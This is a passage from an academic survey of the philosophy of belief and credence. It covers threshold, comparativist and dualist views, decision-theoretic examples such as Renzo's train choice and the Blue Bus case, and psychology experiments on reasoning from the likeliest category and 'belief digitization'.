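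Kauss separates the tendency to believe from its resilience. Suppose you are equally inclined to expect heads from a coin you have tested thoroughly and from a stranger's coin that may be biased. Ten heads in a row should change your opinion about the stranger's coin much more. Your credences start out the same but differ in resilience. The distinction may also explain how you can believe both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan but be surer of the sum. Your tendency to believe could be complete in both cases, though it would take more to make you give up your belief in the sum.

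Lotteries are a difficulty for this proposal. Someone who knows that her ticket has one chance in a million of winning may be extremely confident that it will lose, yet have no inclination to believe outright that it will, however long she thinks about it. Kauss could say that something blocks her tendency to believe, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. But her knowledge that the ticket might win seems to be what blocks it, and that knowledge also helps determine her credence. A tendency to believe can also be stronger than the credence. A man about to take a drug that makes people believe they are being followed may have a strong tendency toward that belief while being quite sure that nobody is following him. The account therefore has to count only tendencies of the right kind, and it is hard to specify these without mentioning how confident the person is.

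### Doing without credences

Richard Holton doubts that people form credences at all. He argues that we are too limited to keep a degree of confidence in every proposition and adjust all those degrees whenever we learn something. Instead, he says, we treat some possibilities as live and ignore others. Someone who believes outright that it will rain treats only rain as a live possibility. Someone with what Holton calls a *partial belief* treats both rain and no rain as live, and this partial belief has no degree. Terry Horgan also thinks it is a myth that people have a degree of confidence, with an exact value between 0 and 1, in nearly every proposition they can understand.

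Horgan's complaint is hard to answer if credences must be exact and cover every proposition, but it leaves room for rough credences in the few propositions that someone has considered. Holton's replacement is too coarse to substitute for these. Sam treats a fall as a live possibility whether he thinks its chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and the difference ought to affect whether he crosses. He could instead have an outright belief about the chance, but then the problems for belief-first views return, such as Amy's uncertainty about a package whose arrival she knows has a probability of 0 or 1.

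### Bets, preferences and primitive credence

If people have credences, we need to explain what the numbers measure. On the older definition, they are betting prices. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) state this definition more exactly in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, as the ratio of a bet's fair price to its prize, assuming that this ratio is the same for different prizes.

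Besides the problems with high stakes and with people who don't care about winning, the bet can interfere with what it is meant to measure. Suppose Nadia is 0.95 confident that she will make no bets today. She should pay nothing for a bet on this, because buying it would make her lose. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* explains such cases by the fact that your confidence in something may differ from your confidence that it would be true if you bet on it.

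Other accounts use preferences in general. In a simple version of Frank Ramsey's method, you consider a gamble that gives you your best outcome, worth 10, if it rains, and your worst, worth 0, if it doesn't. If you are indifferent between the gamble and a sure outcome worth 7, your credence in rain is (7 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.7. More ambitious theories prove that if all your preferences meet certain conditions, you choose *as if* you were maximising expected utility with some probability function. But Lyle Zynda pointed out that the same preferences also fit functions that break the laws of probability, if you change the rule for combining them with utilities. Konek also notes in *Comparative Probabilities* that two people who were as indifferent to everything as the Zen monk could still disagree about which things are more likely.

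Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reviewed accounts based on bets and preferences, and accounts on which your credences are whatever best makes sense of your behaviour. They judged that all of them fail and concluded that we should treat the concept of credence as primitive, and understand it through its connections with evidence, action and surprise instead of a definition. This is a reasonable conclusion about the concept, but it doesn't follow that the state is basic, because a reduction can hold without a definition. Water reduces to H₂O, for example, even though the concept of water isn't defined as H₂O.

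Preferences can still be useful for measuring credence even though these definitions fail. In *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, Elliott (2020) favours an approach like Ramsey's, in which the way beliefs typically affect preferences explains what it means for one credence to be twice another. He doesn't claim that credences consist in preferences.

### From comparisons to numbers

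Elliott defines comparativism as the claim that degrees of belief supervene on comparisons of confidence and hold in virtue of them. On this view, the number assigned to a proposition represents its place in a person's confidence ranking. A probability function fits the ranking if it gives one proposition at least as high a number as another exactly when the person is at least as confident of the first as of the second.

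Bruno de Finetti proposed five conditions on such a ranking, which Konek states as follows, in terms of what the person finds at least as likely as what:

- *Non-triviality.* A tautology is more likely than a contradiction.
- *Non-negativity.* Every proposition is at least as likely as a contradiction.
- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
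- *Totality.* For any two propositions, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
- *Quasi-additivity.* If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

Any ranking that fits a probability function satisfies all five. De Finetti conjectured that any ranking which satisfies them also fits one, but Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five possibilities. Imagine five runners, A to E, and a spectator who makes these comparisons:

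| More likely to include the winner | Less likely to include the winner |
|---|---|
| D | A or C |
| B or C | A or D |
| A or E | C or D |
| A, C or D | B or E |

Her ranking can satisfy de Finetti's conditions. But if we add the probabilities in the first three rows and cancel what appears on both sides, we find that "B or E" must be more probable than "A, C or D", which contradicts the last row.

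Dana Scott found a condition that excludes such cases. Whoever wins, the two columns contain the same number of true propositions. If A wins, for example, each contains two. Scott's condition says that when two lists are certain to contain the same number of true propositions, nobody may rank every proposition on one list at least as high as its partner on the other, and at least one higher. For a finite set of possibilities, a ranking fits a probability function exactly when it satisfies this condition together with non-triviality, non-negativity and totality.

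Scott's condition doesn't ensure that only one probability function fits a ranking. The ranking must also be rich enough to rule out the others. For example, someone who finds the six faces of a die equally likely must give each of them 1/6. Leonard Savage gave a more general condition for a ranking that covers every set of possibilities and satisfies de Finetti's conditions. Whenever the person is more confident of X than of Y, she must be able to divide the possibilities into finitely many parts, each so unlikely that "Y or this part" is still less likely than X. Exactly one probability function then fits her ranking. Someone with opinions about a long enough series of coin tosses could divide the possibilities this way, because each exact sequence of heads and tails is very unlikely.

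Real people's confidence rankings have gaps. Konek considers whether copper will pass a certain price in 2025 and whether nickel will pass another. He is not more confident of either, nor is he equally confident of both. This violates totality, so no single function fits his ranking. A set of functions may fit it, if he is at least as confident of one thing as of another exactly when every function in the set assigns the first at least as high a value as the second. Comparativists can count this room for gaps as an advantage over exact credences.

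### Twice as confident

Suppose Sally is about to roll a die and is five times as confident that she will roll at least 2 as that she will roll a 1. Elliott thinks a confidence ranking can capture this ratio in the same way that comparisons of length can. One stick is five times as long as another if it is as long as five copies of the shorter stick laid end to end. Similarly, "at least 2" is equivalent to a disjunction of five incompatible propositions, each as likely as rolling a 1. One objection is that a ranking contains only information about order, since the numbers can be stretched in many ways without changing the order. Elliott replies that the same reasoning would show that no stick is five times as long as another. The comparativist H. Orri Stefánsson has used the analogy with length to defend the view that comparisons are psychologically real and that the numbers only describe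 them.

Elliott objects that the copies are often missing. Suppose Sally is certain that one of Amy, Ben and Cal will win, and has opinions about nothing else. She is as confident of Cal as of "Amy or Ben", and more confident of Ben than of Amy. Both of these sets of credences fit her ranking:

| | Amy | Ben | Cal | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $0.20 |
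| Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −$0.10 |

The bet costs Sally $2 if Amy wins, pays her $1 if Ben wins, and is void if Cal wins. If she takes it on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the natural explanation is that she was more than twice as confident of Ben as of Amy on Monday but not on Tuesday. A comparativist can't give this explanation, because Sally's confidence ranking didn't change.

One could reply that real people always have further opinions. If Sally also knows of a fair lottery with ten tickets, then on Monday she is as confident that Amy will win as that ticket 1 will, and on Tuesday she is more confident of Amy. This makes the example unrealistic but not impossible. Elliott also imagines a nearly omniscient person who has ruled out all but two possible worlds. She can't be unsure about any independent lottery, yet she could apparently be much more confident of one world than of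 the other, or only slightly more confident. A comparativist might deny that there is any difference between these two cases, just as 30°C isn't really twice as hot as 15°C, though we can be tempted to say it is.

Adding a lottery doesn't help with Elliott's other example. After reading sceptical philosophy, Sally thinks that one should never be certain of anything, so she changes each credence *c* to 0.98*c* + 0.01. Her credence is now 0.99 in a tautology and 0.01 in a contradiction, but the order of her credences hasn't changed. Suppose someone offers her a gamble that pays $100 if a certain tautology is true and costs her $1,000 otherwise. With her new credences it is worth 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89, so she prefers $90 in cash. She also prefers a gamble that pays $100 if the tautology is true and $100,000 otherwise to $1,000 in cash, so she isn't merely being cautious. These choices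 make sense if she has slight doubts about logic. But her confidence ranking also fits her old credences, so it doesn't show that she has any doubts.

A comparativist could say that credence depends on comparisons together with preferences, which would distinguish the sceptical Sally from someone who is certain of tautologies. But then credence would no longer depend on comparisons alone. Comparativists also need a further explanation for people whose rankings fit no probability function. A man who is surer of rain than of "rain or snow" can still be much surer of rain than of an earthquake, but the analogy with length explains "much surer" only for people whose comparisons are additive.

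### What is a comparison of confidence?

Comparativists usually take "more confident than" from ordinary speech, but Goodman argues that the ordinary notion doesn't behave like probability. Suppose a coach thinks that Petra will beat Quinn and Rita in a race. It is natural to ask how likely he thinks Quinn is to win, but odd to ask how *confident* he is that Quinn will win. Or suppose Juan thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kg and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77 kg. It sounds contradictory to say that he is confident of each but not confident that he weighs between 75 and 77 kg. If confidence were probability, he could easily be confident of each but not of both together, because the probability of both may be as low as 80%.

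On Goodman's own theory, people have a degree of confidence only in what they think is true. To find it, we rank the answers to a question by how probable the person finds them, then consider the sets that include every answer at least as probable as any of their members. The person's degree of confidence in a proposition is the probability of the largest such set in which every answer guarantees the proposition. Suppose Ann will toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is how many tosses she will need. The answer "one" has a probability of 1/2, "two" 1/4, and so on. The probability that she won't need exactly two tosses is 3/4, but her degree of confidence in this is only 1/2, because any set with more answers than just "one" must also include "two".

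Goodman acknowledges that speakers differ about some of his examples, and that many academics easily use "confident" in the probabilistic way. He also keeps subjective probabilities in his theory, so he is not an eliminativist about them. But if he is right, "more confident than" in ordinary English violates totality, because people have no degree of confidence in what they think is false. Comparativists would then need to start from another relation, most obviously *thinking one thing likelier than another*.

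Konek introduces comparative beliefs as opinions that one thing is at least as likely as another, which sounds like a description of outright beliefs. If they are ordinary beliefs with this content, comparativism is a version of the belief-first view, and comparativists have to explain what "likely" means. The nervous passenger rules out at least one answer. She is surer of a crash than of a safe landing, although she judges the landing far likelier on her evidence, so her comparison is not a belief about what her evidence supports.

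Alternatively, someone may be more confident of rain than of snow because of her degree of confidence in each, just as one person is taller than another because of their heights. If so, comparativists are wrong to explain degrees of confidence in terms of comparisons.

To avoid both results, a comparativist has to treat comparison as a basic state of its own kind. Elliott describes comparative beliefs in roughly this way, as attitudes that relate two propositions and don't come in degrees. As with outright belief, one either has such an attitude or lacks it, but having it doesn't amount to taking any proposition to be true. This position is consistent and suits creatures that can favour one possibility over another without thinking about likelihood. But Sally can be much more confident of one thing than of another, or only slightly more confident. When her ranking is too sparse to account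 for that difference, the natural explanation is that she has a degree of confidence in each.

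## Are belief and credence two separate states?

Dualists reject both reductions. They avoid the difficulties that each reduction faces, but they have to explain why anyone would need both belief and credence. The need for belief is harder to explain, because according to decision theory, credences and utilities are enough to determine what a person should do.

### The Bayesian challenge

Richard Jeffrey thought that Frank Ramsey's theory of degrees of belief had taken everything useful from the ordinary notion of belief. He hoped that there was more to the ordinary notion, but wrote in 1970 that "I have not seen it at all clearly". Robert Stalnaker asked why anyone would single out propositions with probabilities near the top of the scale and give them the "honorific title" of being believed. Mark Kaplan's challenge was that if a person's beliefs and credences lead to the same choice, her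 beliefs are redundant, and if they lead to different choices, she should ignore her beliefs. At the ditch, Sam's belief that he will get across supports crossing, but so does his credence of 0.99. At the chasm, the belief still supports crossing, but he should stay put.

Some philosophers conclude that there are no outright beliefs. The dilemma doesn't establish this on its own, since people may well have states they don't need. Eliminativists also have to assume that we should posit a state only if it helps to explain how people choose. MacFarlane discusses a milder conclusion that he finds in David Christensen's work. We still call people tall even though we can measure them in centimetres, but "tall" has no place in physics. Perhaps "belief" is likewise useful in conversation but has no place in psychology. Krzysztof Posłajko defends a similar compromise about belief in general. According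 to *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, he thinks beliefs may exist without being a natural kind, a category that marks a real division in nature.

A belief-first theorist can use the same dilemma against credences. Suppose Sam believes that he is 99% likely to get across. Given his utilities, this belief already implies that he should cross the ditch but not the chasm, so a separate credence of 0.99 would add nothing. If his credence were 0.6 instead, it is hard to see why he should act on it when he believes the figure is 99%. Dualists can answer that a dog, or Amy waiting for her package, seems to have a credence without the matching belief about probability. To meet the original challenge, they also need to identify something that people do with outright beliefs and could not do with credences.

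### Taking something for granted

Ross and Schroeder (2011) argue in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* that beliefs keep decisions manageable. In their example, Renzo must return a DVD within twenty minutes or pay a $5 fine. The Canal Street Express costs $3 and will get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it will skip his station and make him late. Whichever train he takes, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. He can take for granted that the ticket will work, or include the risk of rejection in his calculation.

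| How Renzo decides | Cases to consider | Expected cost of Broadway | Expected cost of Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it for granted that the ticket will work | 2 | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| Uses his credence that it will work | 4 | $4.5002 | $3.0003 |

He should take the Express either way. Ignoring the scanner changes the figures by at most three hundredths of a cent and halves the number of cases. If he considered ten more risks of this kind, he would have 4,096 cases, too many to work through before the shop closed.

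The same habit can mislead him when more is at stake. Suppose he also takes it for granted that the Express won't break down, although his credence that it will is 0.001. A taxi that is sure to arrive in time costs $12. If the fine for being late is $5, the expected cost of the Express is $3 + 0.001 × $5 = $3.005, so he should ignore the taxi. But if he is delivering a contract and would lose $20,000 by being late, the expected cost of the Express is $3 + 0.001 × $20,000 = $23, and he should take the taxi. If he still took it for granted that the Express wouldn't break down, he would put its cost at $3 and choose it.

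Ross and Schroeder argue that people can't always work out in advance which risks are worth ignoring, because that would mean considering them all. They conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true, which they can override when they notice that a mistake would have serious consequences. On this account, believing something involves having such a disposition. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, quotes a similar view from Julia Staffel, who says that someone relying on an outright belief rules out the possibility that it is false, whereas someone reasoning with a high credence does not. Jonathan Weisberg's *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) also draws on cognitive psychology to argue for two kinds of belief.

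This offers an answer to Kaplan for people with limited time. Ross and Schroeder accept that Renzo should always use his credences if only the quality of his choices mattered. But calculation takes time, and a habit that usually gives the right answer quickly may serve him better overall, even though it sometimes leads him to a worse choice.

High credence alone doesn't do this, since Renzo could be extremely confident that his ticket will work and still include the scanner in his calculation. Ross and Schroeder also imagine Quirin, who treats a proposition as true if his credence is between 0.99 and 0.999999. If his credence is higher than that but still below 1, he treats it only as extremely probable. If belief essentially involves treating something as true, Quirin loses beliefs by becoming surer of them, and no threshold can account for that. A threshold theorist might say that high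 credence *normally* disposes people to take things for granted, as pain normally makes people wince, and that Quirin is unusual.

The certainty view does better, because someone with credence 1 that his ticket will work has no reason to consider what happens if it doesn't. Ross and Schroeder object that he could then never override the disposition, but Clarke and Greco allow his credence to fall when more is at stake. Wedgwood identifies belief with a stable disposition to have a practical credence of 1, which is very close to Ross and Schroeder's own account. So the need to simplify decisions is a good reason to reject a simple threshold, but not to prefer dualism to Wedgwood's view.

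### Does the habit save any effort?

MacFarlane doubts that it does. Something has to alert Sam to stop taking it for granted that he will get across when the ditch turns out to be a chasm, and MacFarlane thinks this would have to be a change in expected utility. He compares Sam to a parent whose teenager is driving for the first time. The parent has to be ready to take over at any moment, so she has to pay as much attention as if she were driving. Robert Nozick suggested that people switch to credences when the stakes rise. MacFarlane replies that how bad a fall would be depends partly on how likely Sam is to survive it, so Sam would need credences even to tell how much was at stake.

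This assumes that noticing a danger takes about as much work as including it in a calculation. A smoke alarm goes off without anyone working out how a fire would spread. Similarly, the sight of the drop might make Sam stop, and only then would he consider how likely he was to fall. Such a crude warning would sometimes fail, and people would then take things for granted when they shouldn't. On Jackson's account of the switch, which suits dualism, a person can keep her belief when the stakes are high but should rely on her credence.

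MacFarlane's second objection is that Ross and Schroeder's account has trouble explaining why a false belief makes a person wrong. If you believe that it will rain and it doesn't, you were wrong. Ross and Schroeder think that if you were instead 0.99 confident of rain, you could fairly say that you never took a stand, because you allowed for the possibility that it would stay dry. They use this difference to argue against any threshold for belief below 1, but their own account also struggles to explain it. Someone betting on a coin may assume, to keep things simple, that it will land heads or tails. If it lands on its edge, she can say that she had only left that possibility out, not denied it. Ignoring a possibility is therefore not enough to make a person wrong if it happens. The same point applies to versions of the certainty view on which people have credence 1 in whatever they leave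 out of a calculation.

### Settled questions, blame and shame

Jane Friedman argues that a belief settles a question in a way that a credence does not. Someone who believes that her keys are in her coat stops looking for them, but someone who is 0.99 confident that her lottery ticket will lose may still want to find out. If belief were a credence of 1, that would explain the difference, because someone who has ruled out every other answer has nothing left to find out. But people often go back to check that they locked the door, even though they would say they believe they did. Either they briefly lose the belief, as Clarke and Greco would say, or people can keep a belief while reopening the question.

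Buchak holds that blame requires belief. Someone whose phone has gone missing should not resent the only man in the room because of a statistic about thieves, however high a credence the statistic justifies. Blame comes in degrees, but the degree depends on how bad the act was, not on how confident you are that the person did it. If you are 0.99 confident that someone stole a chocolate bar, and you believe it, you blame him a little. If you are 0.2 confident that he stole from a hungry orphan, you don't blame him at all, even if the blame he would deserve, multiplied by your credence, is greater than for the chocolate bar. Buchak thinks that one *ought* not to resent a person without believing that he did something wrong. MacFarlane makes the stronger claim that nobody could, because believing it is part of what resentment is.

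Another of his examples draws on work by David Owens. A woman has always heard from her relatives that her ancestors made their money from slavery, and she is ashamed of it. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if the story is true and costs her $100 if it isn't. She should accept only if her credence is above 100/101, or about 0.99, and it may well be lower. It seems she can decline and still be ashamed. A threshold of 0.95 would allow this, but it would also imply that the phone's owner believes the man is guilty. Clarke's version of the certainty view has a different problem. It implies that she stops believing the story when she considers the bet, because she then takes seriously the possibility that her relatives were mistaken, so she should have nothing to be ashamed of. Wedgwood can say that the bet is abnormal and that her standing belief remains.

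A threshold theorist could still reply that perhaps the phone's owner believes the man took it, but resentment also requires evidence connecting him with the theft. That would explain why she ought not to resent him, but it would not fit MacFarlane's claim that she *can't* resent him in her present state.

### Giving reasons to other people

MacFarlane finds it unsatisfying that belief should exist for the sake of a few emotions. He suggests that belief serves to keep track of what a person would accept as a reason. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of something, as the cold counts in favour of wearing a jacket. To treat something as a reason, you have to take it to be a fact, which is to believe it. If you stop believing that it is cold outside but remain fairly confident of it, the cold is no longer one of your reasons, not even a weak one. On this account, people need beliefs in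 order to be resentful, ashamed or proud, because these attitudes, unlike sadness, have to be responses to reasons.

According to MacFarlane, people need reasons to coordinate with one another. Members of a hiring committee may have very different opinions about a candidate, too complicated for any of them to convey in full. They can still agree to hire her because she is the most highly rated teacher. He compares this to digitising a picture, which loses detail but lets the picture be copied exactly. When PayPal's software blocked one of his payments, nobody at the company could tell him why. The software may have been very accurate, he says, and giving reasons might only have made it less accurate. But without a reason, he couldn't tell what to do to get the payment through.

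MacFarlane thus concedes that credences are better for making good choices and avoids Kaplan's dilemma by giving belief a different role. He accepts that a dog could have credences but denies that it could believe anything, because dogs do not give reasons. Yet it is hard to deny that a dog digging where it buried a bone believes the bone is there. MacFarlane also says that people who reason alone tend to look for arguments they could give to others if challenged. If these arguments affect what people do, he still has to say whether people should follow their reasons or their credences when the two conflict.

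It is also unclear whether coordination requires belief. The committee could agree to treat the ratings as accurate even if some members privately doubted them. Those members would accept the ratings in the way Zelda accepts that the tip is $50, and the committee would reach its decision just as easily. MacFarlane can say that a member who did this would not be sharing her own reasons. This seems right, but then belief differs from acceptance in that a believer takes the proposition to be true, and coordination doesn't explain that difference.

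### Weak and strong dualism

Jackson, in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, observes that belief and credence could be tightly connected even if neither reduces to the other. According to *weak* dualism, they always go together; for instance, everyone who is at least 0.95 confident of something also believes it. Bricker (2022), in *I Hear You Feel Confident*, holds that the two states would still be distinct, just as a heart wouldn't be a kidney even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys. According to *strong* dualism, a person can have one state without the other.

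Weak dualism has trouble with the Bayesian challenge. If beliefs always accompany high credences, we can work out a person's beliefs from her credences, as we can with Dorst's "thredences". A weak dualist has to answer that the two states do different things, or that psychologists could tell them apart by how the brain produces them. She also has to explain why one never occurs without the other. A strong dualist doesn't have to explain this, but she does need examples of people who have a belief without a high credence, or a high credence without the belief.

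Strong dualism also has uses that weak dualism doesn't. Suppose two equally well-informed historians disagree about who wrote a letter. Each seems to have good reason to change her mind and good reason not to. Jackson, in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, suggests that each might lower her credence while keeping her belief.

### Believing what one thinks unlikely

The most striking examples for strong dualism combine belief with a low credence. In *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, Jackson and Tan describe Taylor, who believes that her friends and family think ill of her. Her only evidence is that they have been speaking to her less, but her recent move abroad for a demanding job easily explains that. She admits that they probably don't think ill of her, and her credence that they do is low, but she can't shake the belief. She also knows that the belief is irrational, so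 she is epistemically akratic.

On the threshold and certainty views, Taylor's credence is too low for her to have the belief, so she is not irrational. Lowering the threshold until her credence counts as a belief would not explain her irrationality either. In her own eyes, Taylor's belief is irrational because her credence is low. If the two were the same state, that state would be a reason against itself. Jackson and Tan argue that this happens only in peculiar cases, such as the belief "this belief is irrational".

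Perhaps Taylor has two credences in the same proposition, such as 0.8 and 0.2. Jackson and Tan doubt that this is possible, and add that a credence-first theorist would then have to say that she believes both that her family thinks ill of her and that it doesn't, which isn't how she seems. A more developed suggestion is that her mind is fragmented, so that different credences guide her in different situations. Jackson and Tan answer that fragmentation is controversial, and that Taylor is just paranoid rather than pursuing two goals with a useful opinion for each. But fragments need not be useful. When she is alone at night, Taylor might be sure that her family dislikes her, and when a friend asks her about the evidence, she might doubt it. Jackson and Tan themselves say that she need not have her belief and her low credence in mind at the same time, which makes this description easier to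 accept.

One could also question whether Taylor's credence is low. If she avoids calling home and turns down invitations because she expects to be unwelcome, she acts like someone who is confident that her family thinks ill of her. When she says this is unlikely, she may be describing her evidence rather than her confidence, like the nervous passenger who thinks the plane will crash. Jackson and Tan say that people who know something is unlikely on their evidence will *in most cases* have a low credence in it. Taylor may be an exception. To rule this out, they would need to describe how her low credence affects her, for instance by having her bet that her family is fond of her.

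Another of their examples, which comes from Martin Smith, doesn't involve paranoia. A witness who is right 85% of the time says that the bus that hit someone belonged to the Blue Bus Company. You then learn that this company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town. The probability that the witness is right is now

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.23

Smith thinks you can rationally have this credence and still believe that the company was responsible. Jackson and Tan need only the weaker claim that someone could do so, whether or not it is rational. But a reductionist will say that anyone who is really only 23% confident has stopped believing that the company was responsible, and perhaps still believes only that the witness was honest.

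Belief-first theorists say instead that Taylor has two ordinary beliefs, one that her family thinks ill of her and another that this is unlikely. Jackson and Tan object that a low credence is an opinion about her family, not about a probability, and that it should resemble desire and fear, which people have towards the same simple propositions they believe. They accept that this won't persuade a committed belief-first theorist. It probably won't persuade an undecided reader either, because the two beliefs conflict in just the way Taylor finds uncomfortable. Her case is a more serious problem for credence-first views.

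### Frankish's two levels

Keith Frankish tries to explain how both states could guide action without competing. In *Mind and Supermind*, he argues that "belief" refers to two types of state. Partial beliefs, which belong to the basic mind, come in degrees and guide people without conscious thought. Flat-out beliefs belong to the *supermind*, and the chapter *Superbelief and the supermind* (2009) identifies them with policies of using a proposition as a premise.

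Suppose a manager adopts the policy of taking as a premise that a supplier will deliver late, and concludes from this that she should order elsewhere. On Frankish's account, she does so because at the basic level she is confident that she has adopted the policy and wants to stick to it. Her flat-out belief therefore affects what she does by way of her partial beliefs and desires. In *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* (2009), he notes that the same question arises about desire, which we sometimes treat as a matter of degree and sometimes don't.

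According to Ross and Schroeder, Frankish counts someone as having a flat-out belief in a claim if she is confident that she has a policy of using it as a premise and strongly wants to keep to that policy. They object that she could be confident that she had the policy without actually having it. She could also have such a policy for a claim she was certain was false. A barrister who is sure that her client is guilty may still want to keep to her policy of arguing from the premise that he is innocent, but she doesn't believe that he is innocent.

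Toribio thinks that Frankish divides the mind too sharply and asks whether all nonconscious beliefs are partial. Someone who reaches for the light switch in her own kitchen seems to take for granted that the switch is there, without having thought about it. Taylor doesn't fit the division well either. She arrives at her low credence by conscious reflection, and her belief is not a policy she would choose to keep.

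### Belief without credence

Some traditional epistemologists think outright attitudes could guide action without credences. Suppose a company offers you five years of car theft insurance for $10. You live in a fairly safe area and believe nobody will steal your car, so you believe the insurance would be a waste of money. It is still rational to buy it. A Bayesian would say that you have a small credence that someone will steal the car.

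The alternative is to recognise more outright attitudes than belief, such as suspecting, being sure and being absolutely certain. Each represents the world as being a certain way, and is correct if the proposition is true and incorrect if it is false. They differ in how much weight the risk of error gets against the chance of being right. Someone who is sure of a proposition can also believe and suspect it, whereas nobody can have credences of both 0.65 and 0.9 in the same proposition. Belief is then the weakest attitude that normally makes it rational to take something for granted. For example, you can believe that nobody will steal your car but not be sure enough to turn down cheap theft insurance.

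There would have to be infinitely many of these attitudes for them to guide every decision that credences can. A theorist could number them by strength from 0 to 1 and calculate expected utilities using the number of the strongest attitude a person can rationally have towards each proposition. A critic will say that these attitudes are just credences. The reply is that credences, unlike these attitudes, do not represent anything as true, so a credence of 0.3 in rain is not mistaken if it stays dry.

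This difference is real, but it makes the weaker attitudes look strange. Someone about to toss a fair coin needs equally strong attitudes towards heads and tails, or she couldn't work out what to pay for a bet on either. If both attitudes represent their propositions as true, she can know in advance that one of them is incorrect. With credences of 0.5, she makes no such mistake. So the proposal shows that a rich enough stock of outright attitudes could do what credence does, but only by attributing errors to people who have judged the chances correctly.

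### Does a distinct job need a distinct state?

Dualism could be false even if belief does something that a high credence can't. A company's policies have a different job from its directors' opinions, but a policy may consist in what the directors have agreed and intend to do. Similarly, on Ross and Schroeder's reading, Frankish gives flat-out beliefs a job of their own but still explains them in terms of partial beliefs and desires. Two different states can also do the same job, since two different mechanisms could both lead Renzo to ignore the ticket scanner.

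Dualists would have a stronger case if they found people who could no longer take anything for granted but were still more confident of some things than others, or the reverse. They could also argue that the alternatives are no simpler. Jackson says a belief-first view posits fewer kinds of attitude than dualism, but it is unclear whether it is simpler overall.

Dualists also need to explain why a single state does all the jobs they mention, when a person can do some without the others. The woman who is ashamed of her ancestors doesn't take the family story for granted when someone offers her a bet. The barrister takes her client's innocence for granted in court but would not feel indignant on his behalf if the jury convicted him. Someone who goes back to check the door may still have told her family that she locked it. A review of *Mind and Supermind* similarly objects that Frankish's many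 distinctions need not divide beliefs into two neat kinds. If every job required its own state, there would be more than two states. But if one state can do several jobs, dualists need a further reason to deny that credence, or credence together with a disposition, could be that state.

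## What do experiments show about how people reason when uncertain?

Suppose someone thinks it 65% likely that a lake contains one species of snail and 35% likely that it contains another, and has to predict whether the lake will fill with bacteria. The laws of probability require her to give weight to both possibilities. If she considers only the likelier one, dualists can say that she reports a credence but reasons from a belief. Wedgwood can say that the 65% is her theoretical credence and that she predicts from a practical credence of 1. Clarke can say that her credence changed between reporting it and making the prediction. A belief-first theorist can say that she believes the first species is 65% likely to be there and also believes that it is there. If she considers both possibilities, her reasoning refutes none of these views, since all of them predict that people sometimes take uncertainty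 into account.

Experiments record people's answers. To predict those answers from a theory of what belief and credence are, a theorist has to add an assumption about when people rely on which state. A finding might therefore reflect a separate state, a shortcut in using a single state, or only how people answer questions.

### Predicting from the likeliest category

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross published experiments in 1994 on how people make predictions from uncertain beliefs. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil 2015) describes one in which people looked at drawings by several children. A child called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles. When people heard about a new triangle, nearly all said that Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60% confidence. But when they predicted its colour, they considered only the colours that Bob used.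 If 80% of Bob's drawings were red and 20% of the other children's were, the probability of red should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, but someone who considers only Bob's drawings will say 0.8.

When people are unsure which category something belongs to, they often make predictions as if it certainly belonged to the most likely one. Researchers have found this many times, with both artificial and everyday categories. In one study, people read about a visitor who was probably an estate agent but might be a burglar, and predicted what he would do as if he were certainly an estate agent. Ross and Murphy found in *Category-based predictions* that people relied on a single category even when the story emphasised the uncertainty.

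*Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012) reports five experiments in which most people used only the likeliest category, but some consistently combined the categories as they should. People also do better when their own estimates of how likely each category is, such as 65% and 35%, stay on the screen. Others may not be using categories at all. *Speeded induction under uncertainty* reports that people tended to go by how often features occurred together. For the drawings, that would mean looking at the colours of all the triangles, whoever drew them.

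Chen, Ross and Murphy, in *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction*, measured people's predictions by tracking where they looked. The categories were objects of different shapes that moved in various directions, and people's eye movements combined information from several categories. So people can use several possibilities together, at least in guiding their eyes. This suggests that those who consider only one category in a written task are taking a shortcut, though people may use different systems to guide their eyes and to answer questions.

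### Belief digitization

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) argue in *Belief digitization* that people neglect less likely possibilities in other kinds of reasoning too. Across eight studies, they found that people "digitized" their beliefs, meaning that they treated an uncertain hypothesis as simply true or false when making a further inference.

In the 2015 experiments, participants read, for example, that a lake had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails alone could explain both losses, and so could scuta and aspera snails together. Most people found the simpler explanation more plausible. Participants also read whether each explanation "usually" or "occasionally" leads to bacteria growing, and then estimated the probability that the lake had bacteria. Someone who gives weight to both explanations should give a higher estimate when either one "usually" leads to bacteria than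 when it "occasionally" does.

| What people did or learned first | People analysed | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the likelier only | "Usually" for the less likely only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an explanation | 78 | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| Estimated the probability of each (on average 66% and 34%) | 72 | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| Learned that the probabilities were about 65% and 35% | 91 | 66% | 71% | 61% |
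| Learned this, and that "usually" meant about 80% and "occasionally" about 20% | 72 | 34% | 65% | 48% |

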